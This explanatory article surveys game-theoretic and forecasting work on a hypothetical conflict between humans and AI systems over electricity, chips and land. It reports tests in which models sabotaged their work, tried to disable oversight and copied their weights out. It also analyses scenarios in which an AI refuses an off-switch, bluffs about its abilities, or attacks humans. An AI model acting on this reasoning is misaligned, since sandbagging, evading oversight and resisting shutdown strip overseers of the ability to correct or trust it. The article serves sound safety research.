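# Estimating the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI over scarce resources

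## What such an estimate covers

An estimate of the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI is a set of probabilities, one for each way the conflict could end. The hypothetical conflict involves AI systems that can make and carry out long plans of their own, have goals that clash with human goals, and need some of the same resources as people, such as electricity, computer chips, land and materials. Researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) have studied the question with game theory, population models, wargames, engineering calculations and expert surveys. Their answers differ a great deal, partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

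### Why AI systems might want what humans use

The usual starting point is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known versions of the idea in 2008 and 2012. An AI whose only task is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. More energy and computing power would help an AI fetch coffee, prove theorems or make paperclips. An AI needs neither malice nor consciousness to have such aims. In this literature, an AI "wants" something if its actions tend to bring it about, which is roughly how Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the word "goal" in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They add that people would rather shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals they dislike, so the two sides also conflict over whether the AI continues to exist.

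Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically in 2021 that, in a certain sense, it is better for most goals to keep options open. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states, in any of which it can stay for good, and that it cares mainly about the long run. It will then choose the option that contains the state with the highest reward. If we know nothing about the rewards, each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers the room in three cases out of four. With 99 states in the room, it would prefer the room in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

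Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same counting method to reach the opposite result. The paper replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, say 300 ways of counting sheep. By that count, 300 of every 303 agents would now enter the network. Either this is an easy way to remove the danger, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

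Thorstad's larger complaint is that the informal argument shows only that power would help an agent, not that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. To show that AI systems might have similar scruples, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the right moral reasons.

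This evidence is weak, since what a model says it would do can differ from what it does. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. The models deliberately made mistakes in their work, tried to disable oversight, and copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. But those tests do not meet Thorstad's standard either, because copying weights to a server is a much smaller step than taking over a power grid.

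Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He imagines an agent choosing between branches of a decision tree, and counts a branch as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of probability distributions over final outcomes. Under three of the four definitions of "larger" he tries, an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely than not to take the more powerful branch. He also proves that no ranking of all possible branches can predict such an agent's choices. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, whereas an agent that is hard to please wants to raise the odds of a few good ones, and there is no basis for calling either ability the greater power. The theory predicts best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much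 less useful in a world of many strong rivals, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values.

Much of this dispute is about whether a conflict would happen at all, which is a separate question from who would win. As an illustration, an analyst who thinks a conflict has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that AI would have a 40 percent chance of winning it, puts the overall chance of an AI victory through conflict at 4 percent. Readers need to know whether an estimate assumes that a conflict occurs.

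### The contested resources

Contested resources are resources that both sides want but cannot both have in full. Formal models often set the total to 1, so each side's holding is a fraction of it.

Electricity is the easiest resource to measure. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5 percent of world demand. The agency's latest outlook, from November 2026, projects that consumption will reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Chips are a tighter constraint. The agency expects shortages of advanced chip packaging and memory chips to persist for years and slow data centre construction.

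AI accounts for 1.5 percent of electricity demand, too little to crowd out other users worldwide, but planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what the grids there can currently support. The present competition is between people, since companies own the chips and pay for the power. The figures indicate which inputs might run short first if AI systems pursued them for their own purposes, but they are not evidence that AI systems do so.

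### Working without a track record

Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened among relevantly similar cases. A fire insurer, for example, can count past fires. There are no past contests between humanity and AI systems of comparable strength to count. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that for many questions about AI and existential risk, there are no similar cases.

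Humanity's survival record is not enough to estimate the outcome of a conflict with AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies Laplace's rule of succession to that record. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* periods, the rule puts its chance in the next period at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no extinction in the past 100 centuries, the chance for the next century is 1/102, or just under 1 percent. Critch and Krueger offer this as a rough upper limit for natural extinction only. The record is some guide to natural risks, which have changed little in 10,000 years, but it provides almost no information about powerful AI, which is new.

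Researchers rely on scenarios, simulations and forecasts, which are easily confused. A scenario is a specified course of events with stated starting conditions, and it need not be a prediction. For example, a scenario might be that by 2035 AI systems run half of a country's data centres without human sign-off, and then a drought cuts the country's hydropower by a fifth. In a simulation, the analyst writes rules for how each side responds and has a computer or a group of players apply them. If a computer runs the simulation 1,000 times with varied inputs and the AI systems end up with most of the power supply in 300 runs, that 30 percent holds only for those rules and inputs. A forecast is a probability that something will happen in the real world by some date. To produce one, the analyst must also estimate how likely the starting conditions are and how far to trust the rules. If the starting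 conditions have a 5 percent chance and the rules are exactly right, the scenario adds 1.5 percentage points to the forecast.

Choosing the scenarios takes judgement. Convergence Analysis describes how quickly their number grows. Two uncertain features with three possible values each, such as the arrival date of human-level AI and the difficulty of making it safe, give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features with 47 values between them, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of opinion, so the scenarios can be no better as predictions than those opinions.

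### Who, over what, and by when

The analyst has to say who the parties are before modelling the conflict. Salib and Goldstein use two players, "humans" and "AIs". They argue that the first human-level AI might exist in millions of copies, which would amount to a single actor if they shared a goal and could coordinate. That is plausible for copies of one model but less so for the products of rival companies. Salib and Goldstein themselves also describe a case in which two hostile groups of people each succeed in giving an AI their own narrow aims, which brings the AIs into conflict with each other. Critch and Krueger warn that a catastrophe could also result from interactions among many systems, with no single system responsible.

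Outcomes are hardest to classify when some humans ally with an AI against other humans. If a government uses an obedient AI to seize everyone else's chips and power stations, this counts as a human victory under the usual definitions because humans still control the AI, even though most humans have lost. An analyst who cares about the difference has to record such cases separately.

The resource also matters. People can live without advanced chips but not without farmland, so an AI share of 90 percent would be much more serious for farmland.

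An estimate also depends on its time horizon. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, which grows to about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Over ten years the same yearly risk comes to a little under 10 percent, so two people who quote 10 percent and 63 percent may be describing the same yearly risk over different periods.

### Five outcomes, and where extinction fits

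The outcomes must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen; otherwise the probabilities will not add up to 1. A workable list has five entries:

- **Coexistence**: both sides survive and each keeps a lasting share of the resources.
- **Human dominance**: humans keep or regain control of the resources and of the AI systems. This includes the ordinary case in which AI remains a tool and no conflict ever breaks out.
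- **Loss of control**: humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems, but there has been no war and the AI systems do not dominate.
- **AI dominance**: AI systems hold most of the resources and humans cannot reverse it, whether or not humans survive.
- **Mutual destruction**: the conflict ruins both sides' ability to use the resources.

The restriction on loss of control prevents double counting. Dominant AI systems are also beyond human correction, so without the restriction the same future would be counted in two categories. Loss of control still covers cases such as a network of trading programs that nobody can switch off any more but that holds only a small part of the economy, with no settled division between it and its former owners. A war still in progress on the closing date fits none of the five categories, so the analyst needs to decide in advance how to class it, for instance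 by how it eventually ends.

Human extinction is not on the list because it could happen under more than one of the listed outcomes. AI systems could take everything and leave no humans alive, or a war could kill everyone and destroy the machines too. Extinction could even follow a loss of control without any war, if an AI that nobody can stop accidentally poisons the air and later breaks down for lack of maintenance.

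Critch and Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and humans could not stop it, and "unsurvivable" if humans could not live through the change. They suspect that a prepotent AI would usually be unsurvivable. People need oxygen, liquid water, a narrow band of temperatures and complicated food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. The conditions created by a randomly chosen prepotent AI would therefore probably suit humans about as well as those on a randomly chosen planet. Critch and Krueger accept that developers do not build AI systems at random and that the odds depend on how carefully they build them, but they give no numerical estimate.

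So the analyst needs a second column giving the chance that each outcome includes extinction. Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the products gives the total chance of extinction. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of extinction within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Human dominance | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
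| AI dominance | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Mutual destruction | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4.1%** |

Suppose two researchers both accept every figure in this table. One is asked how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so she adds the rows for loss of control and AI dominance and says 22 percent. The other is asked about human extinction and says 4 percent. Readers would think they disagree by a factor of five, although their views are identical. Real surveys can cause the same confusion. The often-quoted figure of about 19 percent, which Salib and Goldstein cite, comes from a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes.

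### Degrees of losing control

Some definitions of "loss of control" are broader than others. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it covers the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding AI that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing could count under the first definition, but plainly not under the second.

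The grading in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is an attempt to sort this out. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then drew up three degrees:

- **Deviation** is harm that people can contain easily, such as the wiped database. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
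- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost. In one example an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. (That says what authors have written about. It does not make extinction a one-in-three chance, and Stix and colleagues give no probabilities.)

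These degrees match the five outcomes only in part. After a Deviation, and after most Bounded events, humans are back in charge, so the final outcome is human dominance, even if the months in between were awful. Strict loss of control corresponds to the extinction column of the table. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, so no degree clearly covers a world in which people survive under permanent AI dominance. The degrees also have no natural place for an AI that does only modest harm but that nobody can ever stop. In principle the method scores severity and persistence separately, but in practice Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a long-lasting, mild loss of control. The playbook works well for describing how bad an incident is, but an analyst still needs the five outcomes to describe who holds the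 resources afterwards.

### Low, moderate and high power

The outcome of such a conflict depends heavily on how powerful the AI is. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into low, moderate and high power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals differ from theirs. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Moderate power covers the wide band between, where an AI would have some chance against humanity but no certainty of winning. They describe this level as roughly human-level ability, with large error bars in both directions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so an analyst has to decide afresh where the strongest systems of late 2026 belong.

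Most strategic models deal only with the moderate level, because the two sides' choices matter most there. If the AI's chance of winning an all-out conflict, *p*, is close to 0 or 1, the winner is nearly certain and neither side's choice of strategy makes much difference. If *p* is in between, each side has something to gain and something to fear from fighting, so threats, bargains and laws can change what happens. Salib and Goldstein say they chose this level because law can make a difference there. They also expect it to last, because they think even very capable AI systems may still find human labour worth paying for.

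Because the strategic model does not apply at high power, it can leave out much of the total probability of AI dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chances of low, moderate and high AI power at 20, 50 and 30 percent. Suppose also that AI dominance has no chance at low power, a 20 percent chance at moderate power according to the model, and a 60 percent chance at high power. The total is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 28 percent, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the high-power case. The 60 percent figure is almost entirely a guess about motive, since a system that could overpower humanity might have no wish to. Thorstad finds the existing arguments about motive inadequate, while on Tarsney's analysis instrumental convergence predicts best when a system has near-absolute power.

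## Whether a dispute over resources ends in a bargain or a war

When two sides want the same power stations, both would usually do better to divide them up than to fight, because war wastes part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of why wars happen anyway from this starting point. He argued that explaining a war requires showing what kept the two sides from a settlement both would have preferred, as well as showing that each hoped to gain from fighting.

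In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He concludes that war is relatively likely, because the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

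Goldstein uses a version in which the resources total 1, a war destroys a share *d* of them, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with chance *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to it on average, and it will accept no smaller share in a peaceful deal. War is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans, so they will agree to any AI share up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), or *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The bargaining range between these limits has width *d*, the amount that peace saves. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the AI side needs at least 0.4 and humans will concede up to 0.6.

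(Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the least that humans would keep, not the most that they would give. At even odds that would shrink the range to the single point 0.4. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the same set-up and has the correct limit.)

Even when a bargaining range exists, either side may be dissatisfied with what it has. Suppose AI systems hold 10 percent of the resources and could expect 40 percent from a war. They have a reason to fight unless humans concede another 30 percentage points. Humans should concede them, because they would keep 60 percent instead of the 40 percent they could expect from fighting. Powell shows that this holds however large the concession is, as long as fighting causes losses and both sides know all the facts.

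Where the deal falls in the range depends on which side has more bargaining power. If one side can make a final offer, it can keep everything saved by avoiding war, so the AI share would be 0.4 if humans made the offer and 0.6 if the AI side did. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that an AI with strong bargaining power and no concern for people can push humans below their baseline payoff, even if it depends on them completely.

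Unequal costs shift the range of possible deals in favor of the side that would lose less in a war. Fearon gives each side its own cost of war, so the AI side's share can run from *p* minus its own cost to *p* plus the human side's cost. Humans' cost could be much higher, because people would die, while an AI with backup copies might lose only hardware. If, for example, the odds are even and war costs the AI side 0.05 and humans 0.4, the AI side's share would be between 0.45 and 0.9. A range that wide makes war easy to avoid, but most of the deals in it give humans less than half of the resources.

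Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability of each side winning, the resources must be divisible, and neither side may prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half. Electricity and chips are easy to divide. The third assumption is less likely to hold for AI. If a system's goal required nearly all the world's computing power, half of that power would be almost useless to it, and it might well prefer the coin toss.

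### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI side estimates its chance of winning at *a*, humans estimate theirs at *h*, and both expect the war to destroy a share *d* of the resources. The AI side then demands at least *a*(1 − *d*), and humans demand at least *h*(1 − *d*). No division satisfies both if these demands add up to more than 1, which happens when *a* + *h* is greater than 1/(1 − *d*).

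With *d* = 0.2, the limit is 1.25. If the AI side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and humans think they have a 60 percent chance, they demand 0.56 and 0.48 of the resources, which adds up to 1.04, so there is no deal. If they expected the war to destroy 40 percent of the resources, they would demand 0.42 and 0.36, leaving 0.22 to spare. If a war would destroy more than half, even two sides that were both certain of victory could reach a deal.

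Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5. In this model, the two countries would have had room for a deal only if they expected the war to destroy at least about a third of what was at stake. The Japanese knew much more than the Russians about both armies, but could not use that knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

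Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain a war, since both sides would gain by sharing information. They don't do so because each has a motive to mislead the other, either by overstating its strength to win concessions or by hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise. An AI would have both motives. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, models deliberately made mistakes in their work, so there is already some evidence that an AI could hide its abilities.

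Better negotiating procedures would help, but Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal research, that none can guarantee peace when a side's strength is known only to itself, even if someone could enforce the treaty. Suppose that *d* is 0.2 and that the AI side is equally likely to be weak, with a 20 percent chance of winning, or strong, with an 80 percent chance. A weak AI side would settle for 0.16 and a strong one for 0.64. If humans offer 0.64, they are sure of peace and keep 0.36. If they offer 0.16, they keep 0.84 when the AI side is weak and get a war worth 0.16 to them when it is strong, which averages 0.50. So they make the low offer, which leads to war half the time. Asking the AI side whether it is weak or strong would not help, because a weak one would claim to be strong.

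Goldstein gives many reasons why it would be hard to predict who would win. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of military victory. Nobody has fought such a war, and much of the fighting might be over information and control of the internet rather than territory. Biological weapons that kill people may not damage computer hardware. Developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions. The systems can also behave unexpectedly in new environments and act far faster than people can.

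These are reasons for uncertainty, which, as Goldstein admits, is not the same as disagreement. Two equally uncertain sides may both put their chance of winning at 50 percent, and then a deal is easy. To explain disagreement, he relies on three further claims: AI systems and people may analyse the same data differently, both would bluff, and many people will assume that AI systems can only ever be docile tools, and so put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent. Human overconfidence is probably the most serious of the three. If *d* = 0.2 and humans are certain of victory, a deal is possible only when the AI side puts its own chance of winning at 25 percent or less.

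Overconfidence fits badly with Goldstein's assumption that both sides are broadly rational. By Fearon's strict standard, rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so overconfidence is a failure of reasoning. It may still be common. If an enemy might be hiding its strength, rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when it refuses to back down. Fearon did not know of a clear case in which leaders in a crisis had done so. However, developers can put an AI system through thousands of tests, which no general has been able to do with an enemy army. These tests are useful only if the system tries its best in them.

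### When one side is growing stronger

Sometimes both sides agree on the odds and know of a deal that is better than war for both, but one of them would have a reason to break the deal later. This is called a commitment problem, and the most important case of it for AI is a shift in power.

In a simple example, humans and an AI side divide resources of 1 in each of two periods, and both periods count equally. A war in the first period settles the division for both, destroying 20 percent of the resources in each and giving the winner the rest. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning that war, so it is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second period the AI side is stronger and concedes only what humans could then expect from a war, which is 0.8*h*, where *h* is their chance of winning at that point. Peace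 is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8*h*, which is less than 1.44 whenever *h* is below 0.55. Humans who expect their chance of winning to fall below 55 percent do better to start a preventive war, even if the AI side offers them everything in the first period.

Suppose humans' chance of winning will fall to 40 percent in the second period. If the AI side promised humans 75 percent of the resources in both periods, humans would get 1.5 and the AI side 0.5, compared with the 1.44 and 0.16 they could expect from fighting now. But in the second period the AI side could expect 0.48 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.25. Humans can foresee this and reject the promise. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, and it may do so even if it doesn't fear an attack.

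The threshold of 0.55 depends on the AI side later conceding as little as it can. If humans could count on keeping the 0.2 saved by avoiding war in the second period, the threshold would drop to 0.30. Powell makes this more favorable assumption but models a dispute that continues indefinitely. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side is still sure to fight when its chance of winning drops in one step by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when *d* is 0.2.

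The results depend heavily on how destructive the war would be, as the table shows for illustrative values of *d*. The last column uses the two-period example, with a 90 percent chance of a human victory now.

| Share destroyed by war | Bargaining range at even odds | Highest sum of the two sides' estimates that allows a deal | Later human chance below which preventive war pays |
|---|---|---|---|
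| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.00 | never pays |

Fear of a rising rival has long been a motive for war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to risk war, but other causes also contributed.

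Goldstein expects the power of AI systems to rise for three reasons. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones.

Sudden gains in AI power are more dangerous than slow ones, because the AI side can compensate humans for a small loss of power out of one period's resources but not for a large one. If the example has a third period and the human chance of winning falls from 90 to 60 percent, war now is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16 to humans. If the whole drop comes right after the first period, humans attack, because peace is worth at most 1.96 to them, which is all of the first period's resources plus the 0.96 they could still get by fighting over the other two. If their chance falls to 75 percent first and to 60 percent a period later, they can still get 1.2 by fighting in the second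 period, and the AI side can bring the value of peace up to 2.16 by conceding 0.96 in the first.

On the peaceful path, humans' share of the resources falls from 96 percent in the first period to 72 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third, but they would not gain by fighting at any point.

AI systems might not gain military strength in jumps. As evidence that they would, Goldstein cites language models' sudden improvements on particular benchmarks. But a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can make steady progress look sudden, and a new ability may take months to give an AI system control of anything physical.

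An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal. Suppose that at even odds either side could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by attacking first. With *d* = 0.2, the AI side would then need a share of at least 0.48 to stay peaceful, and humans would concede at most 0.52. If striking first added more than 12.5 percentage points, no deal would hold. A surprise cyberattack might well add that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other problems more likely to lead to war.

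### Promises by humans and by AI systems

Humans have trouble making credible promises too. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses bargaining with AI systems whose goals clash with ours, notes that an AI unsure whether people will keep their word needs more generous terms. The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how much more generous. At even odds and with *d* = 0.2, the AI side needs 0.4 on average. If it thinks humans will keep their word with probability *k*, and that it gets nothing otherwise, it must ask for 0.4/*k*. Humans will offer at most 0.6, so a deal is possible only if *k* is at least two thirds. If the AI had only a 5 percent chance of winning, a *k* of one sixth would be enough. This is a good reason to make such deals early, with systems too weak to have a good chance of taking over, as Redwood Research suggests.

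AI systems might be better than people at making binding commitments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that choose bargaining programs, each of which takes information about the other agent's program as input. An agent could then make its promises conditional on what it can prove about the other's behaviour. People cannot let others inspect their minds in this way. The same ability makes threats more credible. For example, one of the paper's programs demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in.

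### Bargains that change the balance of power

Chips and electricity are contested resources that also make an AI powerful, so any deal over them changes the odds in the next dispute. Baliga and Sjöström call one version of this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so made them a bigger threat. Fearon gives the example of Finland and the Soviet Union, which went to war in 1939 after Finland refused to give up some tiny islands. The Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

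Goldstein's clearest AI example is an off-switch. Suppose an AI side with even odds of winning a conflict lets humans install a reliable off-switch in return for half of the resources. Its chance of winning drops to 5 percent, and from then on humans need to leave it only 4 percent of the resources. An AI that foresaw this would refuse the switch. Self-improvement raises the same problem in reverse, since an AI that has gained the right to improve itself can later demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power somewhat.

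Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states dividing territory that makes its owner stronger. If a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with the territory it holds, the two make a series of small concessions and never fight. War becomes possible when a small concession brings a sudden jump in strength, for instance by giving one state a foothold across a mountain range. Powell found that even then, if war destroys a fixed share *d* of the benefits, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause fighting. Humans and AI systems might therefore be able to settle a dispute over extra computing power in small steps. An off-switch is harder to introduce gradually, because it either works or it doesn't.

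Small concessions can still add up to a bad outcome for the weaker side. In Fearon's 1996 model, if extra territory adds much to military strength, the side that starts out weaker concedes a little at a time until it has little or nothing left. If extra territory adds only a little, the two sides settle into a stable division. Nobody knows which case better describes computing power, but an AI that can use more chips to build a better AI looks more like the first. The result would be AI dominance without a war, which an analyst who counted only wars would miss.

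Humans could also pay in something that adds little to an AI's strength. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that payments of around ten cents a day might be enough to make some misaligned systems cooperate. Because the sums are so small, people could credibly promise them and build up a record of paying. The idea depends on the AI preferring a small, safe gain to a gamble on taking over, so it would fail with AIs that prefer the gamble, and Fearon's model fails for those AIs too.

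### Limited and total war

A war over resources could end with a new division of them, or with each side trying to destroy the other. Goldstein describes the choice with a small game. Each cell of the table lists the AI side's payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

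Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too, so if both expect total war, they will fight one.

Focal points, an idea developed by the economist Thomas Schelling, have often helped human enemies hold back. They are solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to pick them. For example, if several people can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without communicating, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, borders and the line between nuclear and other weapons can serve as focal points. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own to match ours. Their data centres may even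 be inside human cities, leaving no obvious way to attack them without killing many people.

Fearon finds it far-fetched that two parties who can talk to each other would fail to coordinate on an outcome they both prefer if coordination were the only problem. Humans and AI systems could talk too. They might also find comparable things to protect on each side. For example, people could agree to leave stored copies of an AI's weights alone for as long as AI systems left cities alone.

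Goldstein lists missing focal points as a cause of war, but in his own bargaining model their absence should make war less likely, though more destructive. At even odds, his payoffs correspond to a limited war that destroys 20 percent of the resources and a total war that destroys 80 percent. If both sides expect total war instead of limited war, the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. In estimating outcomes, focal points therefore matter mainly for the probability of mutual destruction once a war has started.

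### Weak points in the argument

Whether a dispute ends in a bargain depends partly on whether someone on each side can make a deal on behalf of everyone and keep it. Goldstein treats humans and AI systems as two unified parties because he thinks the structure of the game matters more than who the players are. But Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in power, and Goldstein himself mentions that leaders might start a war on AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs.

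Humans may fight each other before any conflict with AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the danger that other countries would start a preventive war because they expected the United States to use powerful AI to trample them. It concludes that the United States would find it difficult to make a credible promise of restraint if those countries were very confident that this would happen, but that such a promise could work well if they were merely worried. The mechanism is the same as in Goldstein's argument, but the war would be between states.

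The model is also meant only for AI systems of moderate power, since a far stronger AI side would lose almost nothing in a war. If, for illustration, *p* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.01, the bargaining range runs from about 0.98 to 0.99. A deal is still possible, but it leaves humans with 1 or 2 percent of the resources. If AI systems pass through the moderate level in a few months, there may be little time to bargain, and the prospect of such a fast rise would tempt humans into a preventive war.

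The model gives conditions for war but not its probability. Goldstein writes of a "significant chance" without quantifying it. Fearon accepts a similar limit to his own theory, because secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics and so cannot by themselves explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. Calculating a probability would require knowing how likely it is that the two sides' estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), or that human chances will drop far enough and fast enough. Nobody has measured these likelihoods for AI, although experiments in which language models play conflict games provide some evidence about how such systems bargain.

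### Goldstein's proposals for avoiding war

To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, wargames, and AI systems that analyse data much as people do. These measures would help with bluffing and overconfidence, but they would not stop a preventive war, which can happen even when both sides agree on the odds. A more accurate forecast of AI progress might even lead humans to attack sooner.

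Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and on the use of AI to improve AI, would address power shifts directly. But someone would have to enforce them on rival companies and countries, and developers already use AI to improve AI. By Goldstein's own account, AI systems would have a reason to resist such limits, so people would need to impose them while they still could.

To supply the missing focal points, he suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster. But a territory with its own power stations and data centres would make the AI side stronger, just as ceding islands to the Soviet Union would have strengthened it against Finland.

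He would also like AI systems to have varied designs and to identify with existing countries, which would make it harder for them to act together against humanity. But divided AI systems would find it harder to keep a bargain, since no one could speak for all of them.

The remaining proposals would make peace more attractive. One is to give AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people. Another is to make them citizens of existing democracies or help them found a democratic state, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. That record comes from countries whose voters can die in a war and cannot copy themselves, so it may not hold for AI citizens that could make a million copies of themselves before an election.

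## What each side gains by attacking, trading or taking

In the bargaining model, each side can offer the other a share of the resources. In other models, the two sides have different choices, such as attacking or leaving each other alone, and the predictions range from near-certain war to lasting trade. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much an AI would lose by attacking and how valuable living people would be to it.

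### A game in which attacking always pays

In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans and a moderately powerful AI side can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. Each cell of the table lists the AI side's payoff first and the humans' second.

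| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI side gets 1000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would each get 3000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone.

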